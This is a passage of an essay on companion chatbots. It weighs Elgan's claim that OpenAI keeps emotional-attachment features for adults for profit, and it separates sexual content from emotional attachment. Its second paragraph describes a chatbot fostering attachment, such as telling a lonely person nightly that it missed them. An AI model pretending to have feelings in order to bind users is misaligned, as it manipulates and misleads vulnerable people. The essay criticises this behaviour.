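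Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, challenges the argument about choice by pointing to the teen version, which is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He concludes that OpenAI knows how to remove a harmful feature and leaves it in for adults because it is profitable. The motive is his inference, and many adults would dislike the teen restrictions. But some would welcome them, and respecting adult choice would seem to include letting adults choose an assistant that never pretends to love anyone. OpenAI could offer this as a personality setting without needing to know anyone's age.

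Such a setting would also separate sexual content from emotional attachment, which the dispute often treats as one issue. A chatbot can write an explicit scene between two fictional characters without encouraging the reader to become attached to it. It can also encourage attachment without any sexual content, for example by telling a lonely person every night that it missed them. Some users became intensely attached to GPT-4o even though the product did not offer erotica, so a company could keep its ban on explicit content and still have most of the problem that worried its advisers.
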